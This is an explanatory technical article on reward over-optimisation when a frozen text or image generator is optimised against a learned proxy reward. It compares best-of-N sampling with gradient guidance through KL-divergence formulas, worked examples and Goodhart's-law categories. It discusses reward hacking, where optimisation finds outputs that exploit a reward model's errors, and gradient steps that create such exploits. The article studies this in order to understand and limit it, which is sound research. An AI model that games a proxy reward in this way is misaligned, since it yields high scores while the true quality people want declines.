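# Reward over-optimisation with a frozen generator: best-of-N sampling and gradient-based steering

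## Frozen generators, proxy rewards and over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when raising a score meant to measure quality eventually lowers the quality itself. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem arises in generative models, which produce text or images, because people cannot judge every output. Developers instead train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs automatically, and then look for outputs with high scores.

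A frozen generator is a trained model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay fixed while someone optimises its outputs for a higher score. Retraining the generator can also raise scores, but it changes the weights. Best-of-N draws N outputs from a frozen generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Gradient-based steering uses the derivative of the score to change an output, or the noise or tokens that the generator makes it from.

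### How a generator produces text or an image

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different runs. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. The generator's distribution gives this probability for every possible answer.

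*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how diffusion models are trained. A fixed process adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to real data, and a network learns to predict the clean original from the noisy version. To make a new image, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise. The network estimates the clean image, the sampler moves a small way towards that estimate and usually adds a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats until no noise remains. Early estimates are blurry because they average over many images that the noise could still turn into.

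Flow models also turn noise into images, using a learned velocity. Training draws straight lines from random noise arrays to real images, and the network learns the average direction of the lines passing through each point at each moment. Generation follows those directions from noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. *Generative Models* (2026) describes flow matching as simulating an ordinary differential equation and diffusion as simulating a stochastic one, which adds randomness along the way. In a plain flow model, the prompt and starting noise together therefore determine the image. Many diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler with this property.

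### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models usually learn from pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model, often a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

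Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the probabilities depend only on differences, adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a raw score of 3 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model so that the unoptimised generator scored zero on average. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, was the first to measure over-optimisation systematically in language models.

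The labels are imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such noise can be large. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always marking the better response as preferred, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels changed. Labels can also be too few. The reward models of Gao and colleagues did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

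A more serious weakness for anyone optimising against the score is that training constrains it only on outputs similar to those in the dataset. On other outputs, the network extrapolates. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, though past some point extra length adds nothing. This error has no visible effect on ordinary answers, but it appears when an optimiser searches for high scores and finds very long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation moves outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered and superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. A reward model can therefore rank held-out pairs accurately and still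 fail under optimisation, because the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs and the optimised outputs may not.

### Proxy, true and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score being optimised. The true reward is the quality that the proxy stands for, such as how helpful an answer is or how well a picture fits its prompt. Measuring the true reward directly takes many human judgements, so experiments often replace it with a gold reward, which is the score from a larger reward model or, where answers can be checked, their correctness.

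Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) as the gold model. They trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. Aouad and colleagues built a newer version with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This setup makes thousands of measurements practical, but they show only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not how far the gold model's labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

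As optimisation gets stronger, which for best-of-N means as N increases, the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold (true) reward rises with it at first, then flattens, peaks and falls. Over-optimisation is the region beyond the peak, where a higher proxy reward comes with a lower gold reward. A gap between the two rewards does not by itself show over-optimisation, because the gold reward may lag behind the proxy and still be improving. Over-optimised output can also still be better than unoptimised output, since most of the gain remains just past the peak.

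### The two procedures

In this example of best-of-N sampling with N = 16, the frozen generator is FLUX.1, a text-to-image flow model, and the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall". The proxy reward is ImageReward, a learned model of human preferences between images.

1. Draw 16 independent arrays of starting noise.
2. Run FLUX.1 on each of them with the prompt, which gives 16 finished images.
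3. Compute the ImageReward score of each image for that prompt.
4. Keep the image with the highest score and discard the other 15.

Gradient guidance, the form of gradient-based steering that acts at every step of generation, makes a single image.

1. Draw one array of starting noise.
2. From the current noisy array, let FLUX.1 predict the finished image.
3. Compute the ImageReward score of that prediction.
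4. Work backwards through both networks to find the derivative of the score: for each number in the noisy array, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the score.
5. Multiply the derivative by a chosen guidance strength, add it to the generator's ordinary update, and take the step.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the image is finished.

Best-of-N needs only the scores of finished outputs, so it can use any scoring rule, including a physics simulation or a human judge. It also works on text without modification, since it only has to draw N answers, score them and keep the best. OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by browsing the web. Gradient guidance requires a differentiable reward. Each step also takes more compute because, as *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) notes, the derivative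 has to pass back through the entire generator. Gradient guidance is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete and can't be shifted slightly in the direction of a higher reward. Gradient methods for text therefore work on continuous stand-ins for the tokens, or use the derivative only as a guide to which token to replace.

Noise optimisation is also a form of gradient-based steering. It runs the generator to the end, computes the derivative of the final score with respect to the starting noise, adjusts the noise and runs the generator again.

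### KL divergence and the reward-tilted distribution

Both procedures change which outputs are likely, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose FLUX.1 by itself shows the bicycle in daylight half the time and at dusk half the time, and that after optimisation the shares are 10% daylight and 90% dusk. For each outcome, take its density ratio, the new probability divided by the old. Then average the logarithm of that ratio, using the new probabilities as weights:

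KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. No change would give 0 nats, and a method that always returned dusk would give ln 2, or about 0.69. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping old and new gives 0.51. If the optimised method can return something the generator never could, the KL divergence is infinite. For best-of-N, the standard formula is log N − (N − 1)/N.

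With this measure one can say what a good result of optimisation would look like. Write p(x) for the probability that the generator gives to output x, and r(x) for the reward. The reward-tilted distribution is

p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ sets how much the reward counts. In the bicycle example, give dusk a reward of 1 and daylight 0, and set λ to 2.2. The tilt multiplies the probability of dusk by about 9 and leaves daylight as it was, and after rescaling the shares are 90% and 10%. At λ = 0 the generator's own distribution returns. As λ grows without limit, the probability gathers on the highest-scoring outputs that the generator can produce. Many papers write the formula with a temperature, which is 1/λ, so that their low temperatures mean strong optimisation.

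Researchers treat this distribution as the ideal because it maximises

expected reward − KL / λ

over all possible distributions. The proof, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives in a few lines, needs only algebra. For any candidate distribution q, the quantity above equals (log Z)/λ minus 1/λ times the KL divergence of q from the reward-tilted distribution. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, the reward-tilted distribution wins. The bicycle numbers agree. The 90/10 split scores 0.9 − 0.37/2.2, or about 0.73, against 0.68 for always choosing dusk and 0.50 for leaving the generator alone.

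Reward tilting also preserves the relative probabilities of images with equal rewards, so the generator's variety survives among them. But the formula assumes that r(x) measures what we want. If r is a poor proxy, the tilted distribution is the best compromise between the original generator and that poor proxy, and Lu warns that a large λ risks reward hacking.

Sampling exactly from this distribution is hard. One can approximate it by generating many outputs and picking one at random with weights exp(λ r(x)), as Aouad and colleagues did with 8,192 responses to each prompt. Best-of-N instead always picks the output with the highest score. Exact gradient guidance would need, at every step, the average of exp(λ r) over all the finished images that the current noisy array might become. Practical methods estimate this average from one or a few predictions (the steps above use one), and *How to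 Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that the resulting gradients are biased.

Reinforcement learning often has the same ideal. Developers of language models usually reward the generator for high scores and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model. But this training changes the generator's weights, so the generator is no longer frozen and can drift in ways that a selection from its ordinary outputs cannot. Over-optimisation is common there too, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Gao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and best-of-N against the same kind of reward model, and found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Results for retrained generators are therefore useful for comparison, but they can't be assumed to hold for frozen ones.

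### A wrong proxy and a missed target

Papers use "reward hacking" for two different failures. For Wang and colleagues, hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy while the true reward gets worse. This failure comes from the proxy reward. If ImageReward scores saturated colour too highly, even an exact sample from the reward-tilted distribution will show a bicycle in lurid red when λ is large enough.

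Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, use the term for guidance that over-optimises the reward and loses fidelity to the distribution the generator learned. They take the reward as given and compare samples with the reward-tilted distribution. To isolate the effect, they study cases simple enough to solve by hand, in which the data follow a bell curve or a mixture of bell curves and the reward falls with the squared distance from a chosen point. These cases have no learned reward model, and so no proxy error to exploit, but the usual approximation to guidance still produces samples that cluster too closely around high-reward outputs. In the bicycle example, such a method set to λ = 2.2 would return almost nothing but dusk.

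A wrong proxy and a missed target can look identical in the images, since both give high scores and strange or repetitive pictures, but they need different fixes. Better preference data or a more robust reward model helps only with a wrong proxy, and a more exact sampler helps only with a missed target. A missed target also need not be over-optimisation in the sense of a falling true reward. If the reward is accurate, samples that crowd around its maximum are less varied and less realistic than the generator's own, but the quality that the reward measures may keep rising.

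They can also occur together. A guidance method that steers more strongly than its λ implies will move images sooner into regions where a learned reward is unreliable. We cannot separate the two causes from a rising proxy score and worsening images alone. That requires either a gold reward or a case in which the reward-tilted distribution is known exactly.

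## How far selection and gradient ascent can move a generator's output

Best-of-N has an exact formula for its output distribution, for any generator and any proxy reward without ties. Gradient-based steering has no general formula, but it has an exact one in the simple case where the noise is Gaussian and the proxy reward is linear. That case is enough for a first comparison of the two methods.

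### The best-of-N distribution

Write p(x) for the generator's probability density at output x, as before, and F(v) for the share of its outputs whose proxy reward is at most v. F turns a score into a percentile, so F(r(x)) = 0.9 means that x scores higher than 90% of what the generator produces. Suppose for now that no two outputs have the same score. For best-of-N to return x, one of the N draws must be x and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that gives x, each with density p(x), and the others all score lower with probability F(r(x))^(N−1). Multiplying these together gives the best-of-N density:

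N F(r(x))^(N−1) p(x)

The density ratio is therefore N F(r(x))^(N−1). With N = 4, an output at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely as before, an output at the median becomes half as likely, and an output at the 10th percentile becomes 1/250 as likely. Because F is never more than 1, no output can become more than N times as likely.

This last bound doesn't need the formula, and it holds for any rule for choosing among N draws, even when scores tie. The chosen output has to be one of the draws, and the chance that at least one of N draws has some property is at most N times the chance that a single draw has it. If a generator makes a certain mistake in one answer in a million, best-of-1,000 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning that mistake, however highly the reward model scores it. Likewise, if only one answer in a million is correct, best-of-1,000 has at most a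 one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a correct answer, even with a perfect reward model. Selection therefore depends on the generator's coverage, the probability it already gives to good outputs.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that best-of-N returns. That logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log F(r(x)). For ordinary outputs, the percentile F(r(x)) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For best-of-N it is the largest of N such numbers, and the logarithm of the largest averages −1/N. Substituting this gives

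KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

as Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive it. The reward has dropped out of the result. A reward model that ranked answers by some meaningless property would move the distribution by just as many nats as an accurate one. The KL divergence therefore measures how far the outputs have moved, but it can't tell us whether they have improved.

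Comparing best-of-N with a stricter rule that accepts only outputs in the top 1/N helps explain the formula. Restricting a generator to a set of outputs produces a KL divergence from the original generator equal to the negative logarithm of the set's original probability, which here is log N nats. The divergence for best-of-N is about one nat lower when N is large, because best-of-N returns its best draw even when none reach the top 1/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studied the stricter rule, which keeps drawing until a score passes a threshold, and found that at the same KL divergence, best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the generator more often than the stricter rule does.

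The table shows how slowly best-of-N raises the score as N increases. The win rate is the chance that the chosen output scores higher than one new draw from the generator. It equals N/(N + 1), since each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. The last column assumes that scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate on the proxy | Average highest score |
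|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for the average highest score, found by applying the best-of-N density to a normal distribution. The integral has no simple closed form for large N, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4, for N up to a hundred million. The average grows very slowly because of the double logarithm. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 takes almost 16 times as much computation and adds 0.9 standard deviations to the score.

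The largest best-of-N experiment by Gao and colleagues used N = 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Because the divergence grows logarithmically with N, OpenAI concluded that best-of-N is suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

Ties and repeated outputs make the KL divergence smaller than the formula implies. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N, so the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, as N grows. At N = 10 the true value is already 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40, and its value keeps growing with N.

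Beirami and colleagues proved that log N − (N − 1)/N is always an upper bound, and worked out when it is close. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact as long as the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws. This is a reasonable assumption for long essays, where even the most likely text has a tiny probability. It fails for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the same few answers keep coming up. For prompts of this sort, they found that the formula was already well above their improved bound at about 20 draws from Google's Gemma 9B model. Once N times the probability of the best output is much larger than 1, the error grows without limit.

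*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as images. Two images drawn from independent noise are almost never identical, so for image generators the formula is usually exact unless different images receive the same reward.

Such ties are common when the reward is a simple check. Suppose a program marks answers right or wrong and the generator is right 20% of the time. However large N becomes, best-of-N can at most restrict the generator to its right answers, giving a KL divergence of log 5, or 1.6 nats, from the original generator. Choi and colleagues point out that best-of-N's KL divergence likewise stays small when many outputs tie for a proxy's top score.

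Published graphs that use the formula may therefore overstate the KL divergence at which best-of-N achieved its reward, but they never understate it.

### Ranking and size of score

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling, cubing or exponentiating every score leaves the selected draw unchanged. The reward-tilted distribution, which weights outputs by exp(λ r(x)), also depends on the size of the differences between scores. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still produce a bad tilted distribution if it exaggerates some of those differences.

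The tilted and best-of-N distributions are nevertheless closely related. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) write both as the generator's distribution multiplied by an increasing function of the reward. This function is an exponential for tilting and a power of the reward's percentile for best-of-N. Choi and colleagues show that best-of-N is exactly equivalent to tilting with the reward replaced by the logarithm of its percentile, log F(r(x)), and λ set to N − 1. A log percentile can't rise above 0, so under best-of-N an extreme score has little more influence than an ordinary score near the top.

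Gui and colleagues also found that the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence tilts by the percentile itself rather than its logarithm. Best-of-N comes within one percentage point of that optimal win rate at every N. However, the win rate is measured with the same reward used for selection, so if that proxy is wrong, a near-optimal win rate does not show that the selected outputs are actually better.

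With well-behaved scores, best-of-N and tilting by the raw score also give similar results. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N approximates a reward-tilted distribution whose λ grows roughly as √(2 log N)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. With its correction term, the formula gives a λ of about 3.1 for N = 1,000 and σ = 1. Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with tilting in an experiment and found that, under both methods, the gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

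An extreme error in the reward model can separate them completely. Suppose a generator produces a million ordinary sentences and one faulty one, all equally likely. The ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the reward model mistakenly gives the faulty one a score of 100,000.

Best-of-64 returns the faulty sentence whenever it is among the 64 draws, which happens about 64 times in a million. Otherwise it returns an ordinary sentence with an average score of about 98.5. The size of the error makes no difference, and a score of 101 would have had the same effect.

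Under tilting, the faulty sentence has a weight of exp(100,000 λ), and the ordinary sentences together have a weight of about a million. The two are equal when λ is about 0.00014, because exp(13.8) is about a million. The faulty sentence then has half of the probability, but the best ordinary sentence has become only 1.4% more likely relative to the worst, and the average score of the ordinary sentences has risen only from 50 to 50.1. Raising that average to 90 would take a λ of 0.1, which gives the faulty sentence a weight of exp(10,000). Any λ large enough to improve the ordinary sentences usefully therefore gives the faulty one nearly all of the probability.

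The difference is just as large at equal KL divergence. Best-of-64 moves the distribution by about 3.2 nats and gives the faulty sentence a probability of 0.0064%, whereas a tilted distribution at the same divergence gives it 27%. A limit on KL divergence alone therefore does not prevent this failure.

This example is consistent with Mroueh's proof that, for bounded rewards, the best-of-N and tilted distributions become close as N grows. His bound contains the exponential of λ times the largest possible reward, so a single enormous score makes the bound useless at any realistic N.

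How one samples from the tilted distribution also matters. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study soft best-of-N, their name for the approximation that makes a weighted random choice among N draws. It approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows and exact tilting as N grows. With a finite N, it can return only an output it has drawn, so the density ratio is still at most N. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 sentences for each prompt, but even a pool that large would contain the faulty sentence less than 1% of the time, so their experiment could not have revealed errors this rare.

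Best-of-N is protected in this example because the error is rare. With about 700,000 draws, it would also return the faulty sentence half the time. If the reward model instead overrated 5% of all outputs and placed them above the rest, best-of-64 would return an overrated output 96% of the time. Clipping all scores at 100 would protect tilting as well, because the faulty sentence would then score no higher than the best ordinary one. Ignoring the size of scores also has a drawback. If the score of 100,000 were correct, the sentence would be an extraordinary find, but best-of-64 would be no more likely to return it than if it had scored 101. Which method is safer here therefore depends on whether very high scores are usually errors, and so on how heavy-tailed the proxy's errors are.

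A gradient method might also miss the faulty sentence, because it follows the slope of the reward from its starting point, and an isolated high score may have no slope leading up to it.

### Moving noise along a gradient

A gradient can act on the generation steps of an image generator, on its starting noise, or on the tokens of a language model. The starting noise is the easiest of these to analyse, because its distribution has a simple formula. Write z for the array of noise, in which every number is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose that the proxy reward is

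t = u·z

which multiplies each number in z by a fixed weight from u and adds up the results. Scale u to have length 1, so that t is itself standard normal. A real reward model applied to a real image generator is far from linear in the noise, but this case can be solved completely.

The derivative of t with respect to z is u at every point. Each step of gradient ascent therefore moves z in the same direction, and moving it a total distance s raises t by exactly s. If we move every sample in this way, the new density divided by the old one is exp(s t − s²/2). After the move, t averages s, so the average logarithm of this ratio is s² − s²/2. The KL divergence is

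KL = s²/2

The divergence between the old and new noise distributions is s²/2. Running both through the same generator can't increase it, so the divergence between the old and new image distributions is at most s²/2.

The density ratio has the same form as a reward tilt with λ = s. In this example, gradient ascent on every sample therefore produces the reward-tilted distribution exactly, and no other method could achieve a higher average t at the same KL divergence. Mroueh proves a general version of this limit. When the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no algorithm can raise the average reward by more than the square root of 2σ² KL. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which gives a limit of 3.44. Its actual gain is 3.24, or 94% of the limit.

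The two methods are therefore almost equally efficient per nat, but they differ greatly in how much computation each nat takes. A gradient method can reach s = 10 in a hundred steps of length 0.1. Best-of-N would need about 10^23 samples to reach an average of 10, according to an approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999), which puts the average highest score at the point on the bell curve with 0.5264^(1/N) of the probability below it. The KL divergences would be similar, at 50 nats for the gradient method and about 52 for best-of-N. But the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to s, while the number of samples grows roughly as exp(s²/2). An average of 5 takes about two million samples, and a hundred million samples reach only about 5.7.

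The methods produce different distributions even when their average scores are the same. Moving every sample by 3.24 leaves the standard deviation of t at 1, while best-of-1,000 reduces it to about 0.35. The shifted distribution therefore has more scores well above the average and more well below it. Outputs with t = 5 become 57,000 times more likely after the shift, but best-of-1,000 can make them at most 1,000 times more likely. Most of this difference is in outputs that are extremely rare to begin with, so it hardly affects the KL divergence.

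KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. In the linear example, moving the noise a distance of 10 at right angles to u adds 50 nats and leaves t unchanged. Gao and colleagues give this reason for not using KL divergence to compare optimisation algorithms, and add that a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly affect behaviour while adding very little KL divergence. In practice, Gui and colleagues found retrained language models whose answers varied greatly in length without a matching difference in estimated KL divergence.

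### How the gain divides between truth and error

Now suppose that the proxy reward t is the sum of a true reward with variance 0.8 and an error with variance 0.2. The two are independent and normally distributed, and each is linear in the noise z, along a different direction.

Best-of-N selects samples only by their total, t. The true reward accounts for 80% of the variance in t, so it also makes up, on average, 80% of any given total. If selection raises t by 3, the true reward rises by an average of 2.4 and the error by 0.6.

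Gradient ascent gives the same result. The direction u points partly along the true reward and partly along the error, in proportion to their standard deviations, √0.8 and √0.2. A move of length s therefore shifts the noise behind the true reward by √0.8 × s. Each unit of that shift raises the true reward by √0.8, so the true reward rises by 0.8s. By the same calculation, the error rises by 0.2s.

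With a linear proxy and a linear true reward, both methods give the same true reward for the same increase in the proxy. The true reward never starts to fall under either method, so this kind of error makes the true reward lower than the proxy predicts but never causes over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues derive the same division for a normally distributed reward with independent noise. Since they observed gold rewards that rose and then fell, they concluded that their reward models must also have had another kind of error.

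For small changes, a similar rule holds without any assumption of linearity. Choi and colleagues show that gentle tilting changes the average true reward by approximately

√2 × (covariance of true and proxy reward / standard deviation of proxy) × √KL

The covariance measures how much the two rewards rise and fall together across the generator's ordinary outputs. In the example it is 0.8, and the formula gives 0.8s, since the square root of 2 KL is s. This is why almost any proxy with a positive correlation to the true reward helps at first. But the rule describes only the beginning of the curve. The predictions, which include a further correction for curvature, were tested only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 moves the distribution by 0.19 nats when no rewards are tied.

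### A true reward with a peak

To see how over-optimisation can arise, keep the proxy t as it was and let the true reward be

t − t²/8

This rises from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum of 2 at t = 4, then returns to 0 at t = 8. It could describe a picture that improves as its colours become more saturated, then turns garish while the proxy keeps rewarding more saturation. The formula is an illustration chosen for easy arithmetic, not an experimental result. The averages below include the effect of the spread of t around its mean, so the unoptimised generator starts slightly below zero.

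| Method | Average proxy t | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.34 | 3.2 | 1.63 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 5.9 | 1.91 |
| Gradient ascent, s = 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.88 |
| Gradient ascent, s = 8 | 8 | 32 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent, s = 10 | 10 | 50 | −2.63 |

With 1,000 samples, the average true reward from best-of-N is still rising. Best-of-N would need roughly 20,000 samples to bring the average of t to 4, where the true reward peaks. Even with a hundred million samples, its average true reward would be about 1.6, nearly the same as for best-of-64. Gradient ascent reaches the peak in 40 steps of length 0.1. After another 40 steps, the entire gain in true reward is gone, and after 20 more, the images are far worse than unoptimised ones. The proxy reward rises at the same rate throughout.

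But gradient ascent is no more harmful than best-of-N at the same value of t. If we stop it at s = 3.24, the average true reward is 1.80, close to the 1.91 of best-of-1,000. The difference comes from gradient ascent's wider spread of t, which puts more samples far from the peak. In this example, best-of-N is safer mainly because increasing t further soon takes too much computation. With a gradient method, someone has to decide when to stop, and they can't tell when from the proxy reward.

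Several of these conclusions depend on the shape of the true reward. If it were t − t²/4, it would peak at t = 2, and best-of-64 would already have passed the peak. The average true reward would then fall from 0.92 at best-of-64 to about 0.58 at best-of-1,000. If the true reward levelled off without falling, neither method would over-optimise, and further gradient steps would only waste computation. The exponential growth in the number of samples needed to reach higher scores comes from the bell-shaped distribution of t, not from the true reward. A proxy with heavier tails would let best-of-N reach high scores with fewer samples.

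The equal division between truth and error depends on the gradient acting on noise that varies equally in every direction. Suppose instead that it acts directly on a finished output with two independent features that follow bell curves. Feature a is the true reward, with standard deviation 1. Feature b is a faint texture that nobody cares about, with standard deviation 0.01. The reward model is oversensitive to the texture, so the proxy is a + 10b.

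Among the generator's own outputs, b hardly varies and accounts for only 1% of the variance in the proxy, so best-of-N gets 99% of its proxy gain from the true reward. The proxy's slope is 1 for a and 10 for b, so plain gradient ascent adds 10 units to b for every unit it adds to a. Those 10 units raise the proxy by 100, and only about 1% of the total gain comes from the true reward.

To raise the proxy by 3, best-of-N needs a few hundred samples and raises the true reward by 2.97. For the same proxy gain, gradient ascent raises the true reward by 0.03 and pushes the texture to about 30 times its usual standard deviation. This is a shift of about 440 nats, compared with 4.5 for the reward-tilted distribution with the same proxy gain. Gradient ascent would match best-of-N again if each part of the gradient were scaled by how much the generator varies in that direction. The noise example didn't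 need this scaling because every direction of the noise has the same variance.

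## When a high proxy score stops meaning a high true score

Write V for an output's true reward and U for its proxy reward. The error X is the difference between them, so

U = V + X

An optimiser uses only U. A high U can come from a high V, a high X or some of both. Whether the proxy stays useful depends on how this mixture changes as U rises.

### Noise, extremes and exploits

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can fail. The simplest, called regressional, is selection on noise, which affects every inexact proxy. Outputs with very high scores tend to owe part of their score to a favourable error, so the score overestimates their true reward.

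In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over a familiar range but not beyond it. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases, like a straight line through a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between proxy and goal may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because typical outputs don't show it.

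The other two categories are causal failure, in which someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and adversarial failure, in which another agent games the measure to serve its own goals. A frozen generator has no goals, so adversarial failure in this sense does not arise here. Gradient-based steering can still produce outputs that exploit the scorer, and the closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is a causal failure called metric manipulation, which they illustrate with a teacher who changes the grades and teaches nothing. They note that regressional and extremal failure need only selection, whereas causal failure needs an intervention. Best-of-N only selects, so it can return an exploit only if the generator produces one, while a gradient step changes the output itself and can create an exploit that the generator would never have produced.

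An example from Gao and colleagues' experiments shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-N returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it returned a sentence about the swirling winds of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. If we treat the gold score as V and assume that both scores use the same scale, the error is −0.25 for the sponge and 1.23 for the tornado.

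If the error in the tornado answer's proxy score is noise, it comes from accidents in the comparisons the proxy was trained on, and a second reward model trained on fresh comparisons would usually not repeat it. If the error is extremal, the answer has some property, perhaps its confident explanatory tone, that correlates with quality in the training data but not here. A second reward model would then make the same mistake, unless its training data included answers of this kind. If the answer exploits the scorer, some of its words raise the score whatever the question, and pasting them into an unrelated answer would raise that answer's score too. We can't tell from the two scores which kind of error this is, though an exploit seems least likely, since the generator wrote the sentence within 100 ordinary draws.

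With 30,000 draws, the selected answer was a sentence about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions don't follow the smooth trend of the averages. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual solution, so it makes errors too.

### Normally distributed error

Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow bell curves. Let

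k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

and split V into kU and a remainder, V − kU. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V. The covariance of kU with U is k times the variance of U, which is also Var(V). The remainder therefore has zero covariance with U. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so selecting by U can't change the remainder's average. Any gain in V must come through kU, which gives

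true gain = proxy gain × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the true reward V and the error X both have variance 1, the proxy score U has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Best-of-1,000 raises a normally distributed score by an average of 3.24 standard deviations, so the proxy gain is about 4.6 and the true gain about 2.3. If X instead has variance 9, the proxy gain is about 10 and the true gain about 1.

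k is positive however bad the proxy is, so the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same rule holds when V is normally distributed and the independent error has any distribution, as long as the error stays within a narrow enough range.

Correlation between V and X does not change this conclusion much. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if V and X are jointly normal with covariance C, the multiplier becomes

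(Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C)

The proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated among ordinary outputs only when C is below −Var(V), and in that case even best-of-2 lowers the true reward on average. If the rewards are jointly normal, the average true reward can therefore rise throughout or fall throughout as optimisation increases, but it cannot rise and then fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances and no covariance, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs and about 0.25 within the top 0.1%. They call this case benign because the average true reward keeps growing. A weak correlation among the top-scoring outputs therefore does not by itself show over-optimisation.

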